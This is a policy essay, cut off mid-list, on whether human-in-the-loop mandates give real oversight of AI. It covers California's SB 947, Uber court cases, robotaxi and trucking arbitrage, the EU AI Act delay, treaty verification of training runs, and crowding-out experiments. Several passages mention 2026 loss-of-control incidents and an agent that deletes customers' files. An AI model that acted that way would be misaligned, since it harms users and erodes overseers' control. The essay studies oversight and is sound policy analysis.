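The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organization behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, who had believed a crucial valve was closed when it was stuck open. The operators had relied on an indicator light that showed only that the valve had received the command to close.

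In a less clear-cut case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The driver was held responsible for a crash that, according to federal investigators, an attentive driver would probably have avoided. But the investigators also criticized Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had made such watching most of the driver's job, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

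Companies have an incentive to let human review become a formality, because a reviewer who can't improve their decisions can still take the blame for them. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, cites research by Crootof and colleagues on the different jobs people do in automated systems, including correcting errors, justifying decisions and being accountable for them. A person who signs off on a decision is accountable for it on paper, even if they lack the time, information or authority needed to correct errors.

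The fear of blame also affects what reviewers decide. Reviewers can blame the system if they approve a bad recommendation, but not if they override a good one. That should push them toward agreement, though fear of blame can also have the opposite effect. American judges often overrule risk scores to detain people, perhaps because they will be criticized if someone they release commits a crime, whereas few people notice a needless detention. In both cases the reviewer has a reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards, and the company has no particular reason to object.

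Companies can pass responsibility to each other in the same way. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems, even though those organizations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. The committee wants the duty to prevent harm to fall on whoever is best able to prevent it. Under a human-in-the-loop mandate, that is more likely to be the manager who sets the reviewer's caseload, or the company that built the system, and is rarely the reviewer.

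### What California's new law requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 947, a law on dismissals and discipline, on September 30, 2026. It requires human corroboration and a notice to the worker only when an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system. The definitions in the enacted text don't cover "primarily" (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

The corroboration rule is weaker than it appears because the reviewer may use either "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (an ADS is an automated decision system) or other supporting information. The personnel files and evaluations that CNBC described as required are therefore optional, and SmarterArticles was right to worry that the reviewer could rely on the system's own data.

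An earlier version of the bill would have prevented this. It would have required the employer to direct a human reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis written for a June hearing. Lawmakers apparently removed that phrase ten days before the final vote, on August 21, the date of the last amendment listed in LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). The sponsor's description changed too. Senator Jerry McNerney's office promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* but mentioned only "verification" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, released when the bill passed.

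The same changes removed independent contractors from the bill, replaced workers' right to a copy of their data with a right to a "meaningful, objective description" of it, and dropped a duty to provide the system's actual output on request.

No court has interpreted the law yet. The table shows how the text seems to apply to some typical situations.

| What happens | Does it comply? |
|---|---|
| Software dismisses every warehouse worker whose packing rate stays below a threshold. | No. The employer relied solely on the system. |
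| A manager approves a list of dismissals without opening any of the records. | Probably not, because nobody corroborated anything. But the worker would get the same notice as after a real review. |
| A human resources employee checks that the packing figures behind the score really were below the threshold. | Apparently yes, even if nobody asks why the worker was slow. |
| The employee finds that a broken scanner made the score misleading, and the employer uses the score to dismiss the worker anyway. | No. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer has found misleading. |
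| A manager gives the score some weight, but less than their own assessment of the worker. | Yes, with no corroboration or notice. |
| An app company cuts off a driver who is an independent contractor. | The law doesn't apply. |
| An employer rejects a job applicant because of a low score. | The corroboration rule doesn't apply. |

The third row matters most. The text does not require the reviewer to have any training, independence or minimum amount of time, and it assigns the reviewer to corroborate the decision, not to look for reasons it might be wrong. A company could meet the requirement by having someone confirm that the software's arithmetic was correct.

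The law is stronger on proof, because once an investigator shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to show either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. In New York City, by contrast, an employer's silence proves nothing. The California clause has a drafting slip, though. It applies when a system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but "deactivation" was removed from the main rule and the clause doesn't mention dismissals. A court would probably read it to include dismissals, but an employer's lawyer could argue otherwise.

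The employer pays a penalty of $500 per violation. The statute doesn't make the reviewer liable, though SmarterArticles suggests that the reviewer becomes the legal author of the decision. This law therefore at least avoids creating a moral crumple zone, although an employer might still blame the reviewer internally.

Whether a $500 penalty is enough to deter employers depends on how often they get caught. If a proper review takes $25 worth of a manager's time, the penalty alone deters an employer from skipping it only if the chance of getting caught is higher than one in twenty. Courts can add punitive damages and legal costs, which makes the risk larger. But workers can't sue under the law themselves, although earlier drafts would have let them. They depend on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to act. And a worker may never learn that a system was involved, because the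 employer has to send a notice only if it concludes that it relied primarily on the system.

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a guide for employers, advises them to use trained reviewers and document each review. Documentation can also be a formality if it only involves ticking a box. But if records show when a reviewer opened a file and when they decided, an investigator can calculate how long the review took, which is how Cigna's 1.2 seconds became public. SB 947 doesn't require employers to keep such records.

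### Looking behind the signature

Defenders of these laws can reply that a court can examine what a reviewer actually did, as a Dutch court did with Uber. Drivers from the UK and Portugal sued in Amsterdam, with the help of a drivers' union, after Uber cut them off from its app for alleged fraud. Uber answered that its own specialists had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a lower court accepted this. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for several of the drivers because Uber hadn't shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber hadn't explained what qualifications the reviewers had, and the reviewers hadn't spoken to the drivers.

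Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, adds that Article 22 applies whether a company developed a system or only uses it, so it made no difference that Uber had built the system itself. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give two drivers the information that the appeals court had told it to provide.

Crick reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly wrote in September 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view. The Cigna doctors would fail that standard, and so would the human resources employee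 who only checks the packing figures.

However, the committee's report only makes recommendations. The government had two months to respond, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, it made no commitments by the deadline.

Cases like Uber's also seem to be rare. In 2022, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, collected just over 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions, opinions and pieces of guidance on automated decisions in Europe from the first four years of the General Data Protection Regulation. The collection was incomplete, and companies won some of the cases. Even ten times as many cases would be very few compared with the number of scores that European banks, employers and platforms act on every day. To challenge a sham review, a driver has to suspect that it was one, find a lawyer or a union, and wait for years.

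In New York City, enforcement depended on complaints, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has since promised to be more proactive.

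A campaign that wins a well-worded mandate also needs to secure inspectors, access to records and preferably a right for the affected people to sue. Otherwise an employer can reasonably expect that nobody will check. Checking is easier for some decisions than for others. No agency could check the reviews behind 300,000 denied insurance claims one by one, but only a few companies carry out the largest AI training runs, so a regulator could interview the reviewers of every run.

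Human review of a major training run could become a formality if the reviewer is on the company's payroll, because the reviewer would know that a delay could cost the company many millions of dollars. A law requiring such reviews should at least let the reviewer work for someone other than the company, and require the company to record every objection the reviewer raises and how it responds.

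## Would a mandate move automation to other places or companies?

A company that can't get away with a sham reviewer has to pay for a real one or move the work to a place, company or legal category where the law doesn't apply. Such a move is usually called regulatory arbitrage.

When a rule makes an activity more expensive in one place, companies tend to do more of it elsewhere, usually by putting new offices and equipment there instead of closing old ones. Those that stay often complain that competitors undercut them, officials start to worry about jobs and tax revenue, and both press for a delay, an exemption or repeal. This pressure can also come before anyone has moved, since companies lose nothing by threatening to leave and officials can't easily tell whether they mean it.

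A mandate could shift automation without sending it abroad. A buyer can change suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it replaced one AI company with another. An employer can avoid California's law on automated dismissals by using contractors instead of employees.

### What a three-minute review costs

A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends three minutes on each case adds $3 to the cost of each decision. If the AI system's decision costs 3 cents, the mandate raises the total to $3.03, or 101 times as much. If the system's price halves to 1.5 cents and the reviewer's pay stays the same, a reviewed decision costs 201 times as much as an unreviewed one.

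Escaping the review saves a company $3 per case however cheap the AI gets, so the ratio is a poor guide to whether the company will move. A lender won't relocate to save $3 on a $20,000 loan. But a social media company that had to review ten million posts a day would save $30 million a day. If operating from abroad costs an extra $2 million a year, a company saves money by moving once it has more than about 670,000 cases a year.

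Cheaper AI does matter for decisions that nobody would pay $3 to make. At 3 cents each, a shop can afford to automate decisions worth 50 cents to it, such as whether to query a small refund, but it would lose money on every one if review were mandatory. As AI gets cheaper, more of these decisions become worth automating, and a mandate is especially likely to move them elsewhere. Most of them matter little to AI safety advocates, but the companies that make them will still lobby against it.

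Companies can also cut the cost of review without relocating, by having reviewers spend almost no time on each case. At $60 an hour, the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each denied claim would cost 2 cents. A company that can comply for 2 cents has little reason to relocate, so advocates should expect more relocation under a law that requires real review than under one that requires only a signature.

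Hiring reviewers in a country where they earn $6 an hour would cut the cost to 30 cents. Lawmakers can limit this by setting qualifications that reviewers must meet wherever they work. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, includes licensing and training standards for people who drive or assist autonomous vehicles remotely.

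### Which decisions can move

A mandate is hardest to avoid by moving automation elsewhere when the law can regulate something that doesn't move. The computing behind a loan decision can happen anywhere, but the applicant lives in a particular country and the lender needs a license there. The ratings in this table are rough and assume that someone enforces the rule.

| Decision | What ties it to a place | What can still move | Threat from arbitrage |
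|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a patient | The patient, and the doctor's license | Reading scans, writing up notes | Low |
| Hiring or dismissing local staff | The workplace | The jobs themselves, in some industries | Low to moderate |
| Driving a taxi | The passenger's trip | Testing, engineering jobs, new fleets | Low for the ride, high for the investment |
| Lending to or insuring residents | The customer, and the company's license | The computing and the reviewers | Moderate |
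| Remote services, such as translation | The customer | Almost everything | High |
| Financial trading | The rules of the exchange | Orders, to an exchange elsewhere | High |
| Training AI models and AI research | Existing staff and data centers | The next data center and the next team | High |

Another reason trading is exposed is that a price can change many times in three minutes, so a trader who has to wait for approval loses more than the reviewer's wage.

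A law can apply to companies based on where their customers are. The EU's data protection law, for example, covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there, so a lender with EU customers can't avoid the restrictions on automated decisions just by running its software in another country.

AI development is harder to keep in one country. A developer can't quickly move its researchers or a finished data center, but it can build its next data center abroad. Lawmakers could respond by regulating the sale of models. For example, they could ban the sale of any model unless accountable people had approved its training. A developer that wanted customers in a large market would then have to comply even if it trained its models elsewhere.

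That would not cover a model the company uses only for its own research, and those are the models that help build their successors. The EU's AI Act has this gap because it generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market.

### Where the driverless vehicles went

Driverless vehicles offer the best available test, because some US states require a human operator and others don't. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that the states are writing these rules without federal regulations.

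According to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*, three northeastern states (New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts) effectively bar driverless taxis by requiring a person in the driver's seat. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had tested eight cars with safety drivers in New York City, but its permits expired on March 31, 2026. Meanwhile, it was carrying passengers in 11 other cities, with about 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 paid rides a week, and had announced eight more cities for 2026. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) reports that Waymo launched rides without a safety driver in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio in February 2026.

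Understanding AI's *Waymo’s next five cities are all in red states* links Waymo's choice of Republican-leaning states to laws in other states. New York requires a driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel. The obstacle it describes in Massachusetts is the lack of a clear legal path to a driverless service, which differs slightly from an outright requirement for a human. But the pattern isn't strictly partisan, since in the summer of 2026 Waymo was also preparing driverless operations in Denver and San Diego, both in states with Democratic governors (Waymo, 2026).

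New York's rule has kept a person at the wheel, as supporters of human drivers would want, and the trips didn't move to Texas because the passengers are in New York. But the investment went elsewhere, along with the driving experience that improves the technology. It's unclear how much of this the rule caused, since Waymo might have preferred cities with little snow and wide roads anyway. Still, the company grew to 400,000 rides a week without New York, so a local mandate can protect local work while hardly slowing the technology.

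Automation has moved more in trucking, but trucking is a worse test of mandates. Until April 2026, California banned autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, with or without a human on board. Lawmakers passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human in such trucks, and Governor Newsom vetoed both. Companies that avoided California were therefore responding to a ban, and perhaps to the prospect of a mandate.

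FleetOwner's *Newsom vetoes California's anti-autonomous truck bill* reports that California's political atmosphere pushed Kodiak and Waymo to move most of their testing to Texas. The Next Web's *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road* (2026) reports that Kodiak began hauling freight without drivers in Texas in January 2025, and Aurora followed in May. Aurora's routes within Texas include Fort Worth to El Paso and Laredo to Dallas. Mogg's *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (2026) confirms that some trucks on Texas roads in October had no backup driver.

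FleetOwner points out that a driverless truck can run for close to 24 hours a day, whereas drivers must rest. A company that has to keep a driver on board therefore loses much of the truck's working day as well as paying the driver's wages, which gives it more reason to move somewhere without a mandate.

### Officials under pressure

California's officials worried about competition well before they lifted the ban. FleetOwner's *Road to humanless trucking hits a California-sized political pothole* quotes a letter in which the governor's economic development office opposed the 2023 bill and said it could hurt the state's competitiveness and supply chain. In his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom pointed lawmakers to 35 jurisdictions, including neighboring Arizona and Nevada.

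The rules that replaced the ban require a human operator only temporarily. A manufacturer of heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to operate commercially. This compromise might suit other kinds of automation, because a company can remove the human by producing evidence instead of by leaving the state. But because the requirement eventually ends, it doesn't help anyone who wants people to stay in their roles permanently.

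States don't always give in to the threat of losing an industry, particularly when the workers a mandate protects are organized and push to keep it. The head of the California Labor Federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state, according to Fortune (2023). On August 5, 2026, Teamsters California, a union that represents drivers, asked a court to repeal the new rules, arguing that the Department of Motor Vehicles had failed to study their economic impact properly. Xavier Becerra, then a candidate for governor, had promised to reverse them, according to The Next Web.

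The European Union delayed its mandate before it had cost anyone much. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms that the date for the listed uses moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The new date for regulated products is August 2, 2028. The postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first companies would have had to comply.

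The official reasons for the delay are mostly practical. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs, but they didn't claim that companies were leaving. The European Commission did present its proposal for the delay as part of a program to make Europe more competitive and lighten the burden on businesses. The delay is therefore good evidence that worries about competitiveness can weaken a mandate, though it does little to show that the mandate had driven anyone away.

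The new regulation also lets companies avoid Article 14 by launching early. A company that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the December 2027 deadline can generally keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Developers update software often, so many will lose this exemption quickly, but a company with a stable product now has a reason to launch before the deadline and then change the product as little as possible.

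### Washington and the states

In the United States, companies that dislike a state's AI law can ask the federal government to override it, which is cheaper than moving. By late November 2026, they still hadn't obtained a statute that does so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts so far:

- In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".
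- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC answered that the commission has no power to override state law.

California had the most to lose, since it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). It later passed its law on automated dismissals anyway. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were regulating AI more, despite the president's warning. In May, however, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based mainly on notice. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI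 had sued over the original act, but no court had ruled yet. A lawsuit can evidently weaken a law without a judgment, much as a company's threat to leave can without a move.

Congress could still change this. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The leading bill now is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their rules for organizations that use AI, so a sign-off rule for employers would probably survive. A state law requiring human approval of training runs would be less certain to survive. It doesn't clearly fall within any of the three areas,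 but a developer could argue that it does if the law also required an auditor's report.

Trahan now wants the bill to set a minimum that states may exceed, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. A federal minimum would give companies less to gain from choosing a state for its lax rules, because no state could go below the minimum. A law that blocked state rules for three years and replaced them with little would leave developers lightly regulated across the whole country.

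### Rules that travel

So far, the threat of arbitrage seems to have weakened these rules at least as much as arbitrage itself has. There is also evidence that strict rules can spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 because companies around the world often follow EU rules. Bradford's conditions for it are a large market, officials who can enforce the rules, strict standards, a target that can't easily leave (such as consumers), and a product that a company can't cheaply make in separate versions for different markets.

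Apple, for example, gave its new iPhones a USB-C port worldwide in 2023 after the EU required one, since making two designs would have been inconvenient. But when the EU made Apple allow rival app stores, Apple at first did so only in the EU, because it is much easier to vary software by country than to vary a port.

In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung published the main analysis of whether the effect would extend to AI, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They thought it likely that companies would follow at least parts of the AI Act outside the EU, and that foreign governments would copy at least parts of it. They considered the effect on companies especially likely where large US technology firms sell high-risk systems. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more cautious the same year. He expected the act to influence AI in internationally traded products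 and large online platforms, but to matter much less for software built for local clients. In 2024, Marco Almada and Anca Radu worried that other countries could copy the act's reliance on product-safety methods, which don't protect fundamental rights well.

All of these assessments came before the EU postponed its high-risk rules. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) expects that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027. Even if that's right, they won't necessarily do the same for customers outside Europe.

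Companies may well keep one product for all markets, but whether that spreads a mandate's requirements beyond Europe probably depends on the kind of mandate. A stop button or a screen that explains the system's output is part of the product, so once a company has built it for Europe, it costs little to include everywhere. Under a sign-off rule, the human reviewer isn't part of the product. The reviewer's time costs $3 on every case, and a company can easily pay for it on European cases only. Similarly, Aurora and Kodiak install their equipment in ordinary production trucks, which still have a cab, so they can put a driver in a truck in one state and leave the seat empty in another.

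For advanced AI, the effect could be stronger than for sign-off on routine decisions. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer would rather not train separate versions for Europe and the United States. If a large market required human approval of training before a model could be sold there, the developer would probably seek approval for the model it sells everywhere. It could instead stay out of that market for a while, particularly if it expected voters there to demand the product and blame their own government for not having it.

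OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept their headquarters in California despite the AI laws the state has passed, which is some evidence that regulation doesn't quickly drive developers away. But those laws cost them little compared with what they spend on training, and a rule that could delay a major model by several months would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

### What a treaty would have to verify

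An international agreement could close the remaining gaps, and it might not need every country. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. If one country taxes a company less, others can collect the difference, so a country gains little by staying out. Countries could similarly refuse to sell chips to, or buy models from, developers that train without human approval. The main weakness of such a system is that countries can negotiate exemptions, as the United States later did for its own companies under the tax agreement.

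Like a national regulator, treaty inspectors could realistically check major training runs but not routine decisions. Even for training runs, they would have to establish several things:

- where the largest runs take place, which is the easiest part because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity;
- whether a developer has divided a run into smaller ones, or labeled it as something else, to stay below the threshold for approval;
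- whether AI systems are already doing the work that people are supposed to approve first;
- whether the people who approved a run could really have refused.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to override the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that a regulator can check that a company appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person can still override the system when it matters.

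Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, considers whether companies could prove that their oversight is real by promising to pay clients if it fails. The payment would have to exceed the loss, because clients can't always prove that a failure occurred. If they can prove it half the time, the company must pay at least twice the loss for clients to break even on average. Courts must also be willing to enforce that amount, and the company must be able to pay it. This could work for a botched legal document, but not for a catastrophe in which the loss would exceed everything the developer owns.

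Inspectors would need other evidence, such as how often reviewers had delayed a run or demanded changes, and whether they caught planted flaws. Governments have let rivals inspect sensitive sites before. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year of their nuclear forces, until the visits stopped in 2020. Those inspectors mostly counted missiles and warheads, and inspectors could count chips in much the same way. But to find out whether a reviewer was free to refuse, they would have to question the reviewer in private and read the company's internal messages.

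## Would winning a mandate weaken pressure for technical safety?

Even a well-enforced human-in-the-loop mandate could leave advanced AI more dangerous if it does little to reduce the danger but persuades people that the problem has been solved. Critics of these mandates fear that such false reassurance would weaken pressure for technical safety, which is work on AI systems themselves to make them behave as intended and to make their failures detectable.

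This fear combines four causal claims. Any could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Voters relax. | People who learn that a mandate has passed become less willing to back stricter rules than similar people who don't hear about it. |
| Legislators move on. | Legislatures that pass a mandate then do less about frontier AI than comparable legislatures that didn't pass one. |
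| Companies advertise a human in the loop instead of fixing their systems. | Companies that add human review cut their spending on safety, or their systems improve more slowly than competitors' systems. |
| Advocates spend scarce effort. | Groups that campaign for a mandate put less staff time and money into technical standards, and nobody makes up the difference. |

Outsiders can check advocates' effort most easily, because groups publish what they ask for. The safety groups' letter to the Senate in September 2026 left out human sign-off, so there is little sign yet that advocates are diverting effort from technical safety.

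The damage also depends on how much public pressure achieves now. Companies have other reasons to work on safety, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, but public pressure probably has some effect. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls the public reaction to those incidents fierce and credits the safety community with keeping up pressure on companies. The companies' own engineers were presumably alarmed too, so it's hard to say how much of the slowdown the public caused.

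### A small measure and a carbon tax

The closest experiments come from climate policy, where critics had long suspected that painless measures undermine support for painful ones. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, the economist Richard Thaler remarked in 2017 that the only source cited for this view was a newspaper op-ed, which Loewenstein had co-written. The three researchers then tested the idea in six experiments, published in 2019.

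Participants imagined they were policymakers. The painless measure was a "nudge", which steers people without taking away their options. Power companies would have to enroll households in a renewable energy plan, but any household could opt out. The painful measure was a carbon tax of $40 per ton. In the first three experiments, everyone read about both measures. Half could then pass the tax or nothing, while the rest could pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Many in the second group passed the nudge without the tax, even though they could have passed both.

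| Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge | With the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, told how the tax would raise everyday prices | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people, told the same | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people, told the same, but offered a nudge about retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people, asked about one measure at a time | 61% | 43% |
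| 321 graduates of a public policy school, asked the same way | 76% | 59% |
| 379 people, asked the same way | 70% | 60% |

In the last three rows, the first figure comes from people who decided on the tax before the nudge, and the second from people who decided on the nudge first. The second order better resembles a campaign that wins a mild law and then asks for a strong one. More than half of the policy graduates had held jobs that influenced public policy, so they are the group in these experiments most like legislators.

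In the final experiment, the researchers told another group that the nudge would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. This group also decided on the nudge first, but 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of the group that wasn't told this. Support for the nudge was nearly the same (79%, compared with 82%). If people respond to AI policy the same way, advocates could admit that a mandate does little for technical safety without losing the mandate.

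The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The three smallest drops could each be due to chance. The third and fourth rows come from almost identical tests, yet one drop was about 8 points and the other 19. The surveys were also short and asked about hypothetical choices, and a voter who hears about a law on the news may forget it before the next election.

It is also unclear whether voters have the same motive with AI. A carbon tax makes heating and travel more expensive, so people have a reason to hope that a cheaper policy will be enough. Most voters would never notice what a safety standard costs an AI developer. When the researchers told another group that revenue from the carbon tax could reduce other taxes, support rose to 73%, which suggests that cost matters. But emphasizing the tax's effect on prices didn't make the nudge more damaging in the experiment that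 tested this directly.

People could still be reassured because they overestimate what the milder measure does. Participants generally thought the nudge would reduce pollution at least as well as the tax. People might make a similar mistake about human review, given how much legitimacy an overseer with no described powers gave a program in an earlier experiment.

### When small steps help

*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews the research and concludes that such effects are often small and that campaigners can avoid them. In one experiment it cites, the effect was strongest among people who thought voluntary energy savings were making enough progress. The review also reports that learning about geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming) needn't reduce support for cutting emissions if people hear that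 geoengineering can't solve the problem alone.

Other researchers have found the effect in new settings. The citation index Exaly lists a 2021 study in which payments for household recycling crowded out support for other waste policies, and a 2022 study in which prompts to save energy crowded out support for national climate policy. But Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz reported in 2016 that Germans who learned about a form of geoengineering bought more carbon offsets than those who didn't. In 2021, Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber found that focusing on personal green behavior rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it.

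Raimi explains the mixed results by suggesting that small actions encourage larger ones when people see them as similar. Someone who buys efficient light bulbs is more likely to plan to buy efficient appliances, whereas promoting plastic recycling to students reduced their support for a campus nature-preserve fund. The retirement nudge seems to conflict with this explanation, because it had nothing to do with climate and yet did not reduce support for the carbon tax. The explanation and the result could both be true if a measure does the most damage to support for another when it addresses the same problem by a very different method. A rule that a person must approve an AI system's decisions would then risk reducing support for a rule about how developers build the system.

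The reasons a campaign gives may also matter. Raimi cites research in which asking households to change their behavior for the environment raised support for climate policy, while asking them to do so to save money lowered support or did not raise it. Unions have good reasons to promote a sign-off law as job protection, but voters who accept that argument may not connect the law with controlling advanced AI. Safety advocates would want to present the law as one step toward that control, so the two groups would have to agree on a message.

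### Weak laws that lead to strong ones

Political scientists who study "policy sequencing" expect early, modest laws to make stronger ones easier to pass. In 2015, Jonas Meckling and three colleagues argued that when governments begin by supporting clean energy, they create companies with a stake in it, which later help to pass carbon pricing. A modest law can also create an agency with expert staff who learn where the law falls short. Manuel Linsenmeier, Adil Mohommad and Gregor Schwerhoff found in 2022 that large economies tended to adopt carbon pricing after a series of other climate policies. This fits the theory, but countries that care more about the climate probably pass more climate laws of every kind.

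American drug regulation shows how the process can work. In 1906, Congress banned mislabeled and adulterated drugs but didn't require manufacturers to show that their drugs were safe. The officials who enforced the law collected examples of harmful products they had no power to remove, and displayed them in 1933. Four years later, a company dissolved a new medicine in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. Officials could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938, Congress required evidence of safety before sale.

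The weak 1906 law had produced people who knew what to ask for when a mass poisoning led Congress to pass a stronger one. But that took 32 years, which is longer than AI safety advocates expect to have, and nobody can tell whether Congress would have acted sooner without the 1906 law.

A sign-off law might also weaken pressure for technical safety by creating jobs for reviewers, who would have reason to defend human review even where an automated check works better, as it did in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands. An agency that employs engineers and can inspect AI companies is more likely to press for technical safety. Advocates who want a mandate to lead to stronger technical safety should care at least as much about who enforces the law as about how many decisions it covers.

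An early law can also block later ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. A mandate that overrode state law in the same way could stop the states from going further even if voters still wanted them to.

There is little evidence that legislators lose interest after passing one AI law. California passed a law on the safety of frontier models in 2025 and its law on automated dismissals a year later. But critics worry about the reverse order, in which the mandate comes first, and California passes more AI laws than most states.

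### Humanwashing

Companies can advertise human involvement without a mandate. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare such claims to greenwashing. They define humanwashing as language that presents AI systems in the best possible light without disclosing uncomfortable facts. They write that online claims that a human in the loop guarantees oversight are now so common they dominate AI-generated search summaries on the subject.

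They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" is so soothing because "loop" has two meanings. Engineers first used the word for a control system in which information flows from sensors and instructions flow back to a machine. In everyday speech, a friend who keeps you "in the loop" only keeps you informed and normally expects you to do nothing. A company can therefore use a phrase that suggests control to describe someone who only receives information.

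Wilson and colleagues would largely drop the metaphor for decision systems, because most of these systems have no path for a decision to return to its source. That seems to go too far. The phrase is useful if it means that nothing happens until a person acts, and a statute can define it that way. Their practical test is better. When a company mentions a human in the loop, they suggest asking what effect that person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it.

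Laws can encourage humanwashing too. Wilson and colleagues point to a European proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. It would have given companies a reason to say a human was involved without explaining what the human did. A mandate could have the same effect by giving companies an official label to advertise. But it could instead make misleading claims riskier if it defined human review strictly and let regulators punish false claims.

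*Humanwashing* is a conceptual paper, so it doesn't measure whether the public believes these claims or whether companies that make them neglect safety. Wilson and colleagues propose observing the people who are supposed to intervene and asking them how often they override the AI. To test whether companies advertise instead of fixing their systems, researchers would also need to track the systems' error rates and the companies' safety budgets over several years.

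### An experiment on voters

The AI polls discussed earlier don't show whether a human-in-the-loop law makes people less willing to support stricter rules. The question about local data centers came closest, but respondents had to choose between a ban and safety standards, so it doesn't show that passing one law reduces support for another.

A survey experiment could test this without inventing a law, because many Californians have probably never heard of SB 947, the state's new law on automated dismissals. Researchers could randomly assign Californians to five groups:

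- one reads nothing about any new law;
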